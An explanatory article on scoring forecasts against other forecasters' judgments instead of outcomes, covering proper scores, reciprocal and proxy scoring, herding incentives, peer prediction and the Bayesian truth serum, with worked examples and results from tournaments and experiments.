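# Intersubjective forecasting: scoring predictions against other forecasters instead of outcomes

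## Why score a forecast against other forecasts?

Intersubjective scoring means grading forecasts against other people's judgments instead of against what later happens. Researchers use it for questions that nobody can check in time, such as how likely a pandemic is to kill a billion people this century, or how many lives a law would have saved if a parliament had passed it. Forecasters usually state a probability and wait for the question to *resolve* (for its outcome to become known). A formula then turns the gap between the probability and the outcome into a score. Tournaments that score forecasts this way have identified "superforecasters", people with a record of top accuracy on short-range questions. An intersubjective score can use the same formula, with another person's forecast in place of the outcome.

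### Scoring against outcomes

The most common scoring formula is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, as the survey *Forecasting* (2020) recounts. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives rain an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Many tournaments add the squared differences for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score and extends the scale to 0–2 but doesn't change forecasters' rankings.

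The Brier score is *proper*: forecasters do best, by their own lights, by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has a 70% chance. If she reports 70%, she expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 90%, she expects 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse. In general, a forecaster who believes *p* and reports *r* expects

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)².

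The term *p*(1 − *p*) reflects how uncertain the event is, and the forecaster cannot change it. The term (*r* − *p*)² is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only when *r* equals *p*.

Plausible-looking formulas can lack this property. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a large online forecasting platform, gives an example with a die. The score is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, and higher scores are better. Someone who correctly believes the chance of rolling a six is about 17% will average 0.72 by reporting that and 0.80 by reporting 5%, so the rule rewards overconfidence.

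### Where outcome scores fail

Even a proper score works only if the question has an outcome and the forecaster will be around to care about the score. Outcome scoring is therefore impossible or much weaker for questions that resolve decades from now, questions about human extinction, and questions about policies that no government adopts.

Long-range forecasts are less reliable partly because forecasters don't get feedback on them. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed attempts to predict when AI systems will do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They found that the field has no resolved forecasts, so no one can check whether forecasters are calibrated (for example, whether events they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time).

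Delay can also encourage dishonest forecasts when the timing of the payoff depends on the answer. Otherwise, a distant or unlikely check weakens the incentive to be honest but doesn't reverse it. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that a proper score stays proper even if the chance of anyone ever checking the forecast is small. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, analyse questions that can resolve "yes" at any moment but "no" only at the deadline, such as whether a huge volcanic eruption will occur within twenty years. A forecaster who prefers early rewards gives extra weight to the futures in which the eruption comes soon, and so gains by overstating its probability. By their formula for the Brier score, someone who gives an event a 40% chance, half of it early, and who values an early payoff twice as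 much as a late one, does best to report 50%.

Hoga and Lehmann looked for this distortion on Metaculus by comparing 775 questions with fixed dates to 798 whose events could happen early. When forecasters said 25%, the event occurred 23.2% of the time on the fixed-date questions and 17.1% of the time on the others. The difference remained after they adjusted for topic and compared each forecaster's forecasts on the two types of question. A general tendency to overestimate change would produce a similar pattern, so impatience is a likely but unproven cause.

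Forecasters can't be rewarded for their accuracy if humanity goes extinct. Lehmann compares this to a firm that asks an employee for the chance that it will go bankrupt this quarter and pays her for accuracy at the end of the quarter. If the firm fails, she isn't paid, so she cares only about her score if it survives. She maximizes that score by answering zero, whatever she believes. Forecasters of human extinction have the same incentive to answer zero.

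Waiting doesn't help to score forecasts about policies that are never adopted. Suppose an organiser in 2020 wants to know how many Americans will die of COVID-19 with a mask mandate and how many without one. The organiser will be able to check at most one of those forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) add in *Reciprocal Scoring* that the difference between the two may not measure the mandate's effect. Governments are more likely to impose mandates when deaths are high, so a forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate. They propose asking what would happen if the government imposed the policy immediately, all else equal, and subtracting a baseline forecast. This makes the question clearer but no easier to check. Researchers can check such forecasts in a simulation, though not in a real country. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) copies a saved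 game, changes one thing, plays the altered world forward and scores the forecasts against it.

### A forecast in the place of the outcome

An intersubjective score compares a forecast with other people's judgments instead of the outcome. Those judgments are summarized in a *reference forecast*, which may be the average of a crowd or the median of another team. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes the standard score as the squared difference between the forecast and the reference forecast. If a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance and the reference forecast is 3%, her score is (0.05 − 0.03)² = 0.0004. Himmelstein (2021) sums over both possible outcomes and would get 0.0008.

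The intersubjective score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the reference forecast, equals the extra Brier loss that the forecaster should expect *if the reference forecast is right*. For example, if the reference forecast is 3% and a forecaster says 5%, the score is 0.02², or 0.0004. If the true probability were 3%, a 3% forecast would have an expected Brier score of 0.0291 and a 5% forecast would have 0.0295, which is also a difference of 0.0004.

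Scoring a forecast against other forecasts is faster, because the organisers can compute the score as soon as the reference forecast is in. It may also be more precise. An event with a true probability of 3% fails to happen 97 times in 100, and each time, someone who carelessly said 0% gets a better Brier score than someone who said 3%. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that a crowd's forecast can be a less noisy standard than a single outcome. In that study of 894 participants, intersubjective measures captured forecasting skill more efficiently than scores based on outcomes.

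The squared distance from the reference forecast is still a proper score, but it rewards the forecaster for reporting what she expects the reference to be, which may differ from what she believes about the event. Suppose she believes the probability is 10% and expects the reference to be 3%. If she is right about the reference, her penalty is 0.0049 for reporting 10% and zero for reporting 3%.

The economist John Maynard Keynes illustrated this kind of situation in 1936 with a newspaper beauty contest. The paper prints a hundred photographs of faces, readers pick the six prettiest, and the prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average preference of all the entrants. A reader who wants to win picks the faces she expects the others to pick instead of her own favorites, knowing that they are also trying to predict her picks.

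Suppose everyone expects the top row of photographs to win, so everyone picks it. Game theorists call this an *equilibrium*, meaning that no reader can do better by switching alone. The bottom row would work just as well if everyone expected it to win. The contest has many equilibria, and the rules give readers no particular reason to settle on the one in which they name the faces they find prettiest. The same problem can arise in forecasting panels. If every member reports 50% on every question and the panel's median is the reference, they all get perfect scores even though nobody has learned anything.

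The central worry about intersubjective scores is that a good guess at people's opinions need not be a good guess at the truth. Knowledge that only one person holds is especially at risk of going unreported. Lehmann illustrates this with a computer game that rewards two players for giving a picture the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because her partner probably does not know the species. Lehmann therefore advises against such methods wherever the truth is available. Under a proper outcome score, a forecaster's best report does not depend on what anyone else says.

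The case for scoring forecasts against other forecasts rests on what forecasters believe about each other. If a forecaster thinks the others are able, well informed and trying to get the answer right, her best guess at their forecast will usually be close to her own best estimate of the truth. Karger and colleagues relied on this when they designed reciprocal scoring, which rewards proven forecasters in two separate groups for predicting the other group's median forecast. Other methods require an extra report from each participant. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, for example, asks respondents to predict how common each answer will be and rewards answers that prove more common than predicted.

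Some well-known scores compare forecasters with their peers but are not intersubjective, because they still depend on the outcome. Metaculus ranks people by a "peer score", which takes the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, subtracts the same number for each other forecaster, averages the differences, and multiplies by 100. If three people say 80%, 60% and 50% and the event happens, the one who said 80% gets about +38; if it does not happen, she gets about −80. Her forecast does not affect the numbers subtracted from hers, so she still maximizes her expected score on a given question by reporting what she believes.

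Ranking forecasters also has side effects. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) shows that under the relative Brier score, an older measure of the same type, someone who knows nothing about a question can copy the crowd's average and do at least as well as its average member. Peer scores also depend on the outcome, so a peer score on extinction by 2100 would be available no sooner than a Brier score.

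### The gold and silver standards

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposed tournaments that would use both outcome scores and intersubjective scores. Existential risks, which threaten the survival of the human species, combine most of the difficulties above. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, had led the research that identified superforecasters. The proposal partly criticized his own earlier tournaments, which were limited to questions that resolve quickly and often matter little to policy.

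Outcome scores remained the gold standard in this scheme. For very small probabilities, the paper favored the logarithmic score over the Brier score because a forecaster who calls an event impossible and then sees it happen can recover from the Brier penalty but not from the logarithmic penalty, which is infinite. It also rejected punishing underestimates of extinction risk more heavily than overestimates, arguing that a lopsided score would damage the forecasters' credibility and that policymakers could add caution after receiving unbiased forecasts.

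Intersubjective scores were a "silver standard" for use when forecasts could not be scored against outcomes. The simplest application was *shadowing*, which pairs each long-range question with a prediction of the other team's answer. For example, a team gives its probability of an engineered pandemic within 25 years and also predicts the other team's median. It learns within days how good the second prediction was. Its proponents hoped that shadowing would make people more careful, since Tetlock had found in earlier work that some experts make bolder, more theory-driven forecasts when feedback is far off. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament later tried a related idea. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how its participants predicted one another's forecasts as well as the events.

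The proposal also covered how tournament organisers could find questions worth asking. Teams would build trees of questions leading from near-term events to a distant catastrophe. A good early question is one whose answer would change people's later forecasts and bring them closer together. The proposal's measure of this is an "evidence ratio", which is the gap between the average forecasts under "yes" and under "no", divided by the typical disagreement among forecasters within each branch. In a made-up example, forecasters put the chance of explosive economic growth by 2045 at 45% if AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030 and at 10% if it does not. Whether the Boston Red Sox win the 2030 World Series does not change the growth forecast. Teams would then try to predict each other's trees.

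One proposal scores explanations through a persuasion contest checked against outcomes. A team earns credit when its reasoning lowers the other team's Brier scores. If an argument moves a rival's forecast from 40% to 60% and the event happens, the rival's score falls from 0.36 to 0.16 and the team that made the argument earns 0.20. If the event does not happen, that team loses 0.20.

Estimates of a policy's effect get no such check. Teams estimate how much a measure would cut the probability of a disaster if a government adopted it immediately, and they predict each other's estimates. Policymakers could then compare the reduction in risk with the cost. A $1 million measure that removes one percentage point of risk achieves more per dollar than a $100 million measure that removes two, though a government with $100 million to spend might sensibly choose the larger reduction. The authors conceded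 that two teams can agree because they share a misconception, and that this danger is greatest for policies, because no outcome will ever reveal the mistake.

They therefore set three conditions for trusting an intersubjective score. It should reduce noise, or random scatter among forecasts and needless swings over time. It should reduce bias, or consistent errors in one direction. And it should improve the prediction of outcomes that researchers can check. Reducing noise is worth little by itself, since a panel that always forecasts 50% has no noise. The third condition matters most, and researchers can test it only on questions that resolve.

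Shadowing would provide such a test. Organisers could collect both intersubjective and ordinary forecasts in 2022 and see how well the intersubjective ones predicted the ordinary forecasts of 2023 and 2024. How quickly that link weakened would give some idea of how far to trust it over decades. Karger and colleagues expected intersubjective forecasts to lose accuracy more slowly than ordinary ones as the horizon lengthened, but the curves they drew were conjectures, and they acknowledged that nobody knew how fast the link would fade.

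## How does reciprocal scoring work, and how accurate are its forecasts?

In reciprocal scoring, two teams of proven forecasters predict each other's median forecast without communicating, and each forecaster's prize shrinks with the square of her error. If the other team's median is 300,000 deaths, a forecaster who said 320,000 loses four times as much of the prize as one who said 310,000. Each person submits a single forecast, which also counts towards the median the other team is predicting. Karger and colleagues chose the median over the average so that a few extreme forecasts would not move the target much.

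### Why forecasters would make an effort

Forecasters may skip the work that good forecasts take, because the prize depends only on matching other people. Karger and colleagues give a simplified example in which Anna, Bob and Charlie must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. All three win a large prize if their answers match and nothing if they don't.

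If all three give the same answer, whether 0, 100 million or 500 million, nobody gains by switching alone, so each of these outcomes is an equilibrium. The organiser can't simply reward the careful answer, because she doesn't know which one it is.

The authors then assume that Anna always works hard, whatever the others do, and that Bob and Charlie know at least one person does, though not necessarily who. They also assume that the prize is worth the work and that everyone expects careful forecasters to arrive at the same answer. Bob and Charlie can now win only by matching Anna, so the authors conclude that high effort is the only equilibrium left.

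That conclusion also assumes that Bob and Charlie expect effort from each other. If Bob expects Charlie to answer 0, no answer Bob gives can make all three match, so he may as well answer 0 too. In a tournament that uses medians, one person like Anna isn't enough either. If eleven members of a twelve-person team answer 0 and one answers 500 million, the median is 0, so the method needs teams in which most people do the work.

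A second model in the same paper lets effort vary by degrees. A forecaster who reports *f* gets

*U* = −α(*f* − θ)² − π(*f* − *f̄*)² − *C*(*e*),

where θ is the truth, *f̄* is the average forecast, and *C*(*e*) is the cost of effort *e*. The weight α is how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, and π is the size of the prize for matching others. Effort buys her a private estimate that is right on average and has variance 1/*e*. Her best report is a weighted average of her best guess at the truth and her best guess at the average forecast, with weights in the ratio α to π. In the model forecasters share no other information, so her private estimate is her best guess at both, and she reports it.

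The prize also affects how hard she works. With many forecasters, the average is close to the truth, so her expected loss from errors is about (α + π)/*e*. If each unit of effort reduces her payoff by a fixed amount *c*, her best choice is *e* = √((α + π)/*c*). Quadrupling α + π doubles her effort and halves the variance of her estimate. An organiser who cannot observe the truth can pay for accuracy only by offering a prize for matching.

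The result also requires α to be above zero. If forecasters cared only about the prize, they could all add 10,000 to their honest estimates, and nobody would gain by being the only one to stop. If they care even slightly about the truth, each wants to move her forecast a little closer to her honest estimate, so the shared error does not last.

To discourage laziness, Karger and colleagues suggest recruiting people who value their reputation among teammates and requiring them to contribute regularly to team discussions. Outside judges could also award prizes for the best written explanations, grading them on creativity, logic and factual accuracy.

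Collusion is harder to prevent. Two friends on opposite teams could agree on a number and skip the research. One pair can hardly shift a large team's median, but one friend could still tell the other his team's current median. The authors propose keeping team membership anonymous and monitoring how forecasters reason. They also suggest using more than two teams, so that a forecaster's target is the combined forecast of several teams or the forecast of a randomly chosen member. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, doubted in *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021) that this would stop a dedicated cheater, though he added that most tournaments are open to cheating and usually manage anyway.

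### A randomized trial

Karger and colleagues tested the incentive on questions that would resolve within a month. In June 2021 they recruited participants through Prolific, an online survey platform, and kept 1,284 after excluding people who rushed, failed attention checks or gave logically impossible answers. The ten questions asked about conditions on June 30, such as new COVID-19 cases in New York, the price of oil, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide. For each question, participants gave five numbers. They thought the outcome had a 5% chance of falling below the lowest number and a 95% chance of falling below the highest.

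The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes on a Brier-type score, the squared distance between forecast and outcome. Another competed for the same prizes on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters, who answered the same questions. The control group received no score and could win $100 only by lottery.

The researchers measured accuracy mainly by the squared error of the middle number, the participant's best guess. They expressed errors in standard deviations from the control group's mean, with lower scores being better. The control group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasts raise its mean.

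| Group | People | Median error, best guess | Median error, all five numbers | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unscored control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Scored against outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Scored against the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

The two scored groups performed nearly identically on the main measure (p = 0.40), and both beat the control group. They also spent similar amounts of time and consulted similar numbers of sources. The superforecasters did better than everyone else.

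On the secondary measure, which used all five numbers, people scored against the panel did worse than people scored against outcomes (p = 0.03). This difference is hard to interpret because the measure adds up the squared distance of each number from the outcome, which favors people who bunch their numbers together over people who honestly report a wide range. The outcome-scored group typically gave narrower ranges on eight of the ten questions and equally wide ones on the other two, so its advantage may partly reflect confidence as well as accuracy.

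The two methods may not work equally well, even though the difference between them on the main measure was not significant. The group means were −0.18 for outcome scoring and −0.12 for panel scoring. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.07 in favor of panel scoring to about 0.19 in favor of outcome scoring. The upper end is as large as outcome scoring's average advantage over the control group. To show equivalence, the researchers would have had to decide in advance what difference was too small to matter, and then rule out anything larger.

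Different instructions, rather than the scoring, may explain some of the scored groups' improvement over the control group. The researchers told both scored groups that they were looking for new superforecasters and that winners could enter future competitions. They told the control group to answer naturally, as if a friend had asked.

The scoring in the trial also wasn't reciprocal, because participants tried to match a panel that wasn't trying to match them. The superforecasters on the panel were competing on outcomes. Lehmann considers this much closer to *proxy scoring*, in which a good estimate stands in for the outcome. Participants had good reason to think that the panel knew better than they did, and the instructions told them that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. Two equally skilled teams trying to predict each other's forecasts might behave differently, and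 the trial could not show whether they would settle on Anna's careful answer or on a lazy one.

Lehmann also describes a 2025 experiment by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues on forecasting low-probability events. Forecasts made under proxy scoring were more accurate than those made without scoring, and about as accurate as those made under Brier scoring.

### Thirteen COVID-19 policies

In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues held a tournament in which two teams predicted each other's forecasts. Each team had a dozen forecasters with excellent records. The forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021, and then how many would die under each of eleven policies and two bundles of policies. Subtracting each of these later estimates from the first gave the estimated number of lives that the measure would save. The tournament lasted two weeks, and for the first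 four days forecasters couldn't see their teammates' answers.

The teams ranked the measures in much the same order. The rank correlation between their estimates of lives saved was 0.83 for 2020, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It was 0.85 for 2021, but they judged only five of the thirteen measures for that year. For 2020, the teams agreed less away from the middle of the range, with correlations of 0.60 for the 25th percentile and 0.74 for the 75th.

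The forecasters expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks for everyone and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives in 2020, with a median estimate of 48,000. Their medians for the three measures separately were 20,750, 16,500 and 27,500. These add up to 64,750, so the forecasters apparently thought that the measures would save some of the same lives. They expected a $20 billion prize for a vaccine to save no lives that year.

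Unlike those estimates, the baseline forecasts could be checked against reported deaths. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000 deaths, and the United States reported just under 379,000. For the full year 2021, the panel's median was about 110,000 and its 95th percentile was 300,000, but the country had reported nearly 317,000 deaths by September 29. Estimates of lives saved depend partly on how many people would otherwise have died, so the baseline error casts doubt on their size, though the ranking could still be right.

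Alexander suggested one way the two teams could have made the same mistake. He once looked into the effects of COVID-19 policies himself, decided that one paper was clearly the best, and relied on its results. Two diligent teams could do the same and agree because they relied on the same paper.

Karger and colleagues compared the forecasters' ranking with later research. The forecasters ranked a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from the bottom, and a study of 114 European regions also found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures. The forecasters ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues note that the order in their tournament was stricter than most of those that American states adopted. Because the policies differ in such details, these comparisons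 can reveal a large error but can't establish that the estimates were accurate.

The researchers also surveyed the forecasters anonymously about their honesty. Of the 19 who completed the survey, 12 said they had always reported exactly what they believed, and seven said they sometimes had not. Those seven estimated that their reports differed from their beliefs by 15% on average. All seven said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was wrong. Five thought they could spot patterns in how forecasters would respond, four expected the other team to be biased, and three thought they had information the other team lacked.

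The most common reason points to a flaw in the design. The platform displayed the team's median, so a forecaster could move towards it without learning anything about the disease. Organisers could hide the median, though teammates would still get a sense of it from their discussions. Organisers could also ask each person for her own forecast and a prediction of the other team's forecast, then use the first for policy and reward the second. That would remove both the reason to distort her own forecast and the direct reward for making it accurate.

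### Peer-based scores as a test of skill

Intersubjective scores can also help organisers find good forecasters. *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2021) notes that past accuracy is the best predictor of a forecaster's future accuracy. But new recruits have no track record, and building one takes months. Organisers can immediately measure how close a recruit's forecasts are to the crowd's.

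In *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) worked out when scoring against a proxy should succeed. Their score is based on the squared difference between a forecast and the proxy. It is proper exactly when the proxy is unbiased, meaning it equals the true probability on average, though it can miss on any single question.

Their proxy was the average forecast, pushed towards 0 or 1. With their formula, an average of 70% becomes 0.7²/(0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84%. The adjustment makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. If two people independently find reasons to think an event is likely, their combined evidence is stronger than what either has alone, and a plain average doesn't reflect this.

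The researchers tested the score on data from the Good Judgment Project, the tournament in which Tetlock's team identified superforecasters. They paired people who had answered at least 60 of the same questions, used each type of score to pick the better forecaster in each pair on one set of questions, and checked the pick against outcomes on another set. With 30 questions, they estimated that picking by proxy score was right 73% of the time and picking by outcome score 82%. With four or fewer, picking by proxy score was slightly more accurate, because luck strongly affects outcome scores on so few questions.

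Atanasov and Himmelstein found a similar pattern among 515 forecasters in the same project. They split each person's questions into two random halves. Proxy scores on one half correlated at 0.60 with errors on the other half, while errors on the two halves correlated at 0.74 with each other. Scores on intelligence tests correlated at only 0.27 with accuracy. Proxy scores predicted accuracy better than any other measure they tried that did not require outcomes. Proxy scores based only on people's first forecast on each question still had a correlation of 0.52.

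Results were weaker in a smaller study by Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, which Atanasov and Himmelstein also report. Its 175 participants forecast 11 events. The correlation between proxy scores and errors was 0.66 on the same questions but only about 0.44 on different ones. The scores were also slightly better at picking out poor forecasters than at telling good ones apart, so they are more useful for screening out weak candidates than for choosing an elite panel.

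Organisers can use these scores to improve a crowd's forecast without waiting for any outcomes. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, tried this on 14 sets of human forecasts. They scored everyone with peer prediction rules, which reward a report for how well it helps predict another person's report. For each question, they averaged the forecasts of only the top-scoring tenth of forecasters, or the top ten people if that was more.

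The selected groups were more accurate overall than four standard ways of combining everyone's forecasts, including the simple average. They also did well more consistently across datasets, whereas each standard method did well on some and badly on others. Wang and colleagues tried five different scores, including proxy scoring, and found no significant difference between them, so an organiser might prefer whichever is easiest to explain. *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, a 2023 paper by Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, reports that small groups chosen for their closeness to the crowd, and even single forecasters, can be nearly as accurate as much larger crowds.

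In the Good Judgment Project, though, forecasters competed on outcomes and the researchers calculated the proxy scores afterwards, so nobody had a reason to imitate the crowd. Some people might do so if they knew that organisers were selecting for closeness to it. The seven forecasters who adjusted their COVID-19 estimates had excellent records, which suggests that even very good forecasters can move towards the crowd.

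Organisers could instead test candidates directly to recruit the able teams that reciprocal scoring requires, without first running a tournament for months. Himmelstein and other researchers developed a one-hour exam that combines reasoning tasks with real forecasting questions. The tasks measure skills such as using base rates (how often similar events have happened before) and revising a probability in light of new evidence. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that the exam explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy, and that people who score in the top 20% forecast about as accurately as known superforecasters. The exam would miss some strong candidates, since about a third of the superforecasters who took it scored at or below the 75th percentile.

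## Does scoring against peers reward herding, and can other scores prevent it?

Even excellent forecasters may *herd*, or report what they expect others to say instead of what their own evidence suggests. Scoring against peers encourages herding whenever forecasters share some evidence and hold the rest privately. Economists have worked out how strong this incentive is, and several researchers have designed scores to counter it.

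### The pull towards shared information

*Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) models a large group of people who each want to be close to both the truth and everyone else. The paper is mainly about how financial markets react to central banks' announcements, but the same mathematics applies to forecasters.

Suppose a forecaster must say how many years away a new technology is. She and everyone else have seen a public estimate *y*, and she also has a private estimate *x*. Both are noisy but right on average. Her honest forecast is the weighted average *wx* + (1 − *w*)*y*. The weight *w* is one half if the two estimates are equally precise, and it grows as her private estimate becomes more precise relative to the public one.

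Let *r* be the share of her reward that depends on matching the average forecast, while the remaining 1 − *r* depends on matching the truth. Her best report is then

(1 − *r*) × (her honest forecast) + *r* × (her guess at the average forecast).

To guess the average, she has to consider how much weight the others give to their private estimates. Call that weight *k*. In a large group the errors in the private estimates cancel out, so she expects the average forecast to be *k* times her honest forecast plus (1 − *k*) times the public estimate. If she puts that guess into her best report, the report gives her private estimate a weight of *w*(1 − *r* + *rk*). In equilibrium everyone uses the same weight, so this must equal *k*, and therefore

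*k* = (1 − *r*)*w* / (1 − *rw*).

Suppose the public estimate is 20 years, a forecaster's private estimate is 10 years, and the two are equally precise. Her honest forecast is 15 years, but her report moves towards 20 as matching the others becomes more important.

| Share of reward for matching peers (*r*) | Weight on private estimate (*k*) | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 15 years |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 16.7 years |
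| 0.9 | 0.09 | 19.1 years |
| 1 | 0 | 20 years |

The last row comes from forecasters predicting each other's predictions. If she is scored only on matching the others and thinks they will be honest, she expects their average to be 17.5 years and reports that. If she expects the others to reason the same way, she reports 18.75, and repeating this reasoning moves her report towards 20. Any other number would also be an equilibrium if everyone expected it, but the public estimate is the obvious one to settle on.

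This behavior can make public information harmful. Suppose matching peers accounts for three quarters of the reward, and a website publishes an estimate that is one eighth as precise as each forecaster's private evidence. Honest forecasters would use it to reduce their average squared error by 11%. By Morris and Shin's formula, forecasters rewarded for matching rely on it so heavily that their average squared error rises by a third. Each forecaster is still acting rationally, given what the others do.

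In the model that Karger and colleagues used to defend reciprocal scoring, forecasters have no incentive to herd, because the model assumes that they have no shared information. In that case *w* is 1, and the formula gives *k* = 1 for any *r* below 1, so everyone reports honestly. The assumption is unrealistic for most long-range questions, where forecasters tend to read the same surveys, books and published forecasts.

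Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, proved more generally that when two people earn more the closer their answers are, there is always an equilibrium in which both give the answer that follows from their common knowledge (what both know, what both know that both know, and so on). No payment rule can reliably draw out more than common knowledge without assumptions about how people's information is related.

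They also found that players who reason step by step about each other reach that equilibrium when the question asks for an average, but may not when it asks for a median or the most likely outcome. Two players who both know that an outcome is almost certain can then reason their way to reporting the opposite.

### Will the other team find the same evidence?

Karger and colleagues recognized that a forecaster might ignore private evidence. In their example, a forecaster who has read an untranslated article in an uncommon language might leave it out of her forecast if she thinks the other team hasn't seen it. To counter this, they recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so she should assume that the other team knows about it.

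This argument is weaker for the teams in their own COVID-19 tournament, which had a dozen members each. The chance that all twelve miss the article is 0.9¹², or 28%. Even if one member finds it, that isn't enough, because the target is the team's median. In a 50-person team, about five members would find the article, but the median would hardly move unless they persuaded many of their teammates.

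The members' chances of finding the article may not be independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is somewhere none of them would look, and that otherwise each of them has a 20% chance of finding it. Each person's overall chance is still 10%, but a team of any size misses the article at least half the time. An article is also easier to pass on than a judgment someone has formed over years of experience.

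Organisers could ask everyone to pool their evidence across both teams before forecasting. If nobody has private evidence, *w* is 0 and forecasters do best by reporting honestly. But the teams would then rely on the same sources, so their agreement would be weaker evidence that they were right.

### Peer prediction

Another approach is to change the score so that it rewards people for reporting private evidence even when few others share it. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2005) proposed one such method, peer prediction, in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. As Baillon (2017) summarizes it in *Bayesian markets to elicit private information*, the organiser starts with a prior, meaning the probabilities that people would assign before seeing their own evidence. She uses a participant's report to update the prior, then scores the participant on how well the updated forecast predicts another participant's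 report.

Suppose each member of a panel examines different data and reports whether she found a warning sign. She should expect a 30% chance that another member found a sign if she found one herself, and a 10% chance if she didn't. Under a simple reward for matching, a member who finds a sign does better by denying it, because the other member will probably report that she found none.

Under peer prediction, the organiser converts "I found a sign" into a 30% forecast that the other member will report one, and "I found nothing" into a 10% forecast. The organiser then applies the Brier score, where lower is better. A member who found a sign expects a score of 0.21 if she says so and 0.25 if she denies it, so she expects a better score by telling the truth even though her answer is in the minority.

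The weakness is that the organiser has to know the 30% and 10% figures. If the right figure after finding a sign is 18% rather than 30%, the 10% forecast is closer to it than the 30% one, and the member can expect a better score by lying. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) stresses that all participants must share the prior and the organiser must know it. A website might estimate such figures from thousands of past product reviews, but an organiser asking about a new kind of catastrophe has no similar data.

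### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum doesn't require the organiser to know the prior. Each respondent chooses an answer and predicts what share of people will choose each one. If she chooses answer *a*, her score is

ln(*fₐ* / *gₐ*) + Σⱼ *fⱼ* ln(*pⱼ* / *fⱼ*).

Here *fⱼ* is the share of people who choose answer *j*, *pⱼ* is the share she predicted, and *gⱼ* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions (with *n* predictions, the *n*th root of their product). The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second penalizes inaccurate predictions and is zero if hers are exactly right.

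Suppose a survey asks whether Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania. Everyone predicts that 25% will say "yes", and 40% do. People who answer "yes" score ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and those who answer "no" score ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. Everyone also loses 0.05 for the inaccurate prediction, so the totals are 0.42 for "yes" and −0.28 for "no".

Honest answers score better because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. In the panel example, a member who finds a warning sign expects 30% of the panel to have found one. She also expects those who found nothing to predict only 10%, so she expects the panel's average prediction to be about 16%. She therefore expects "I found a sign" to be more common than predicted. A member who found nothing likewise expects "I found nothing" to be more common than predicted.

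The proof requires a large sample and a common prior. Witkowski and Parkes give an example with three people in which someone who reports honestly expects a score of −0.45 and someone who lies expects +0.30. The number of people needed depends on the prior, so the organiser can't know whether she has enough. Witkowski and Parkes designed a version that works with as few as three people, but only for questions with two possible answers.

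The assumption of a common prior is also doubtful. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, point out that under this assumption everyone who gives the same answer should also make the same predictions, but in practice their predictions vary considerably.

The method takes multiple-choice answers, so an organizer who wants probabilities must divide them into ranges, such as 0–1% and 1–5%. The score treats neighboring ranges as unrelated answers. If a dozen forecasters were spread over ten ranges, each range would also have only one or two forecasters, too few to judge which answers are surprisingly common.

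Weaver and Prelec tested the method by asking 117 students which of 60 names and terms they recognized. Twenty of the items were invented. Students who received a flat fee claimed to recognize 24% of the invented items, while those whose pay depended on the truth serum claimed 13%. Claimed recognition of real items fell only slightly, from 58% to 54%. The researchers also offered some students 25 cents for every item they claimed to know. These students claimed 55% of the invented items without the truth serum and 16% with it.

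Another of their experiments showed that the score depends on how honest the other respondents are. The researchers paid some participants to claim recognition, rather than paying them by truth serum score. They claimed to know 42% of the invented items. When the researchers calculated the group's truth serum scores, claiming to know an invented item scored higher on average than denying it.

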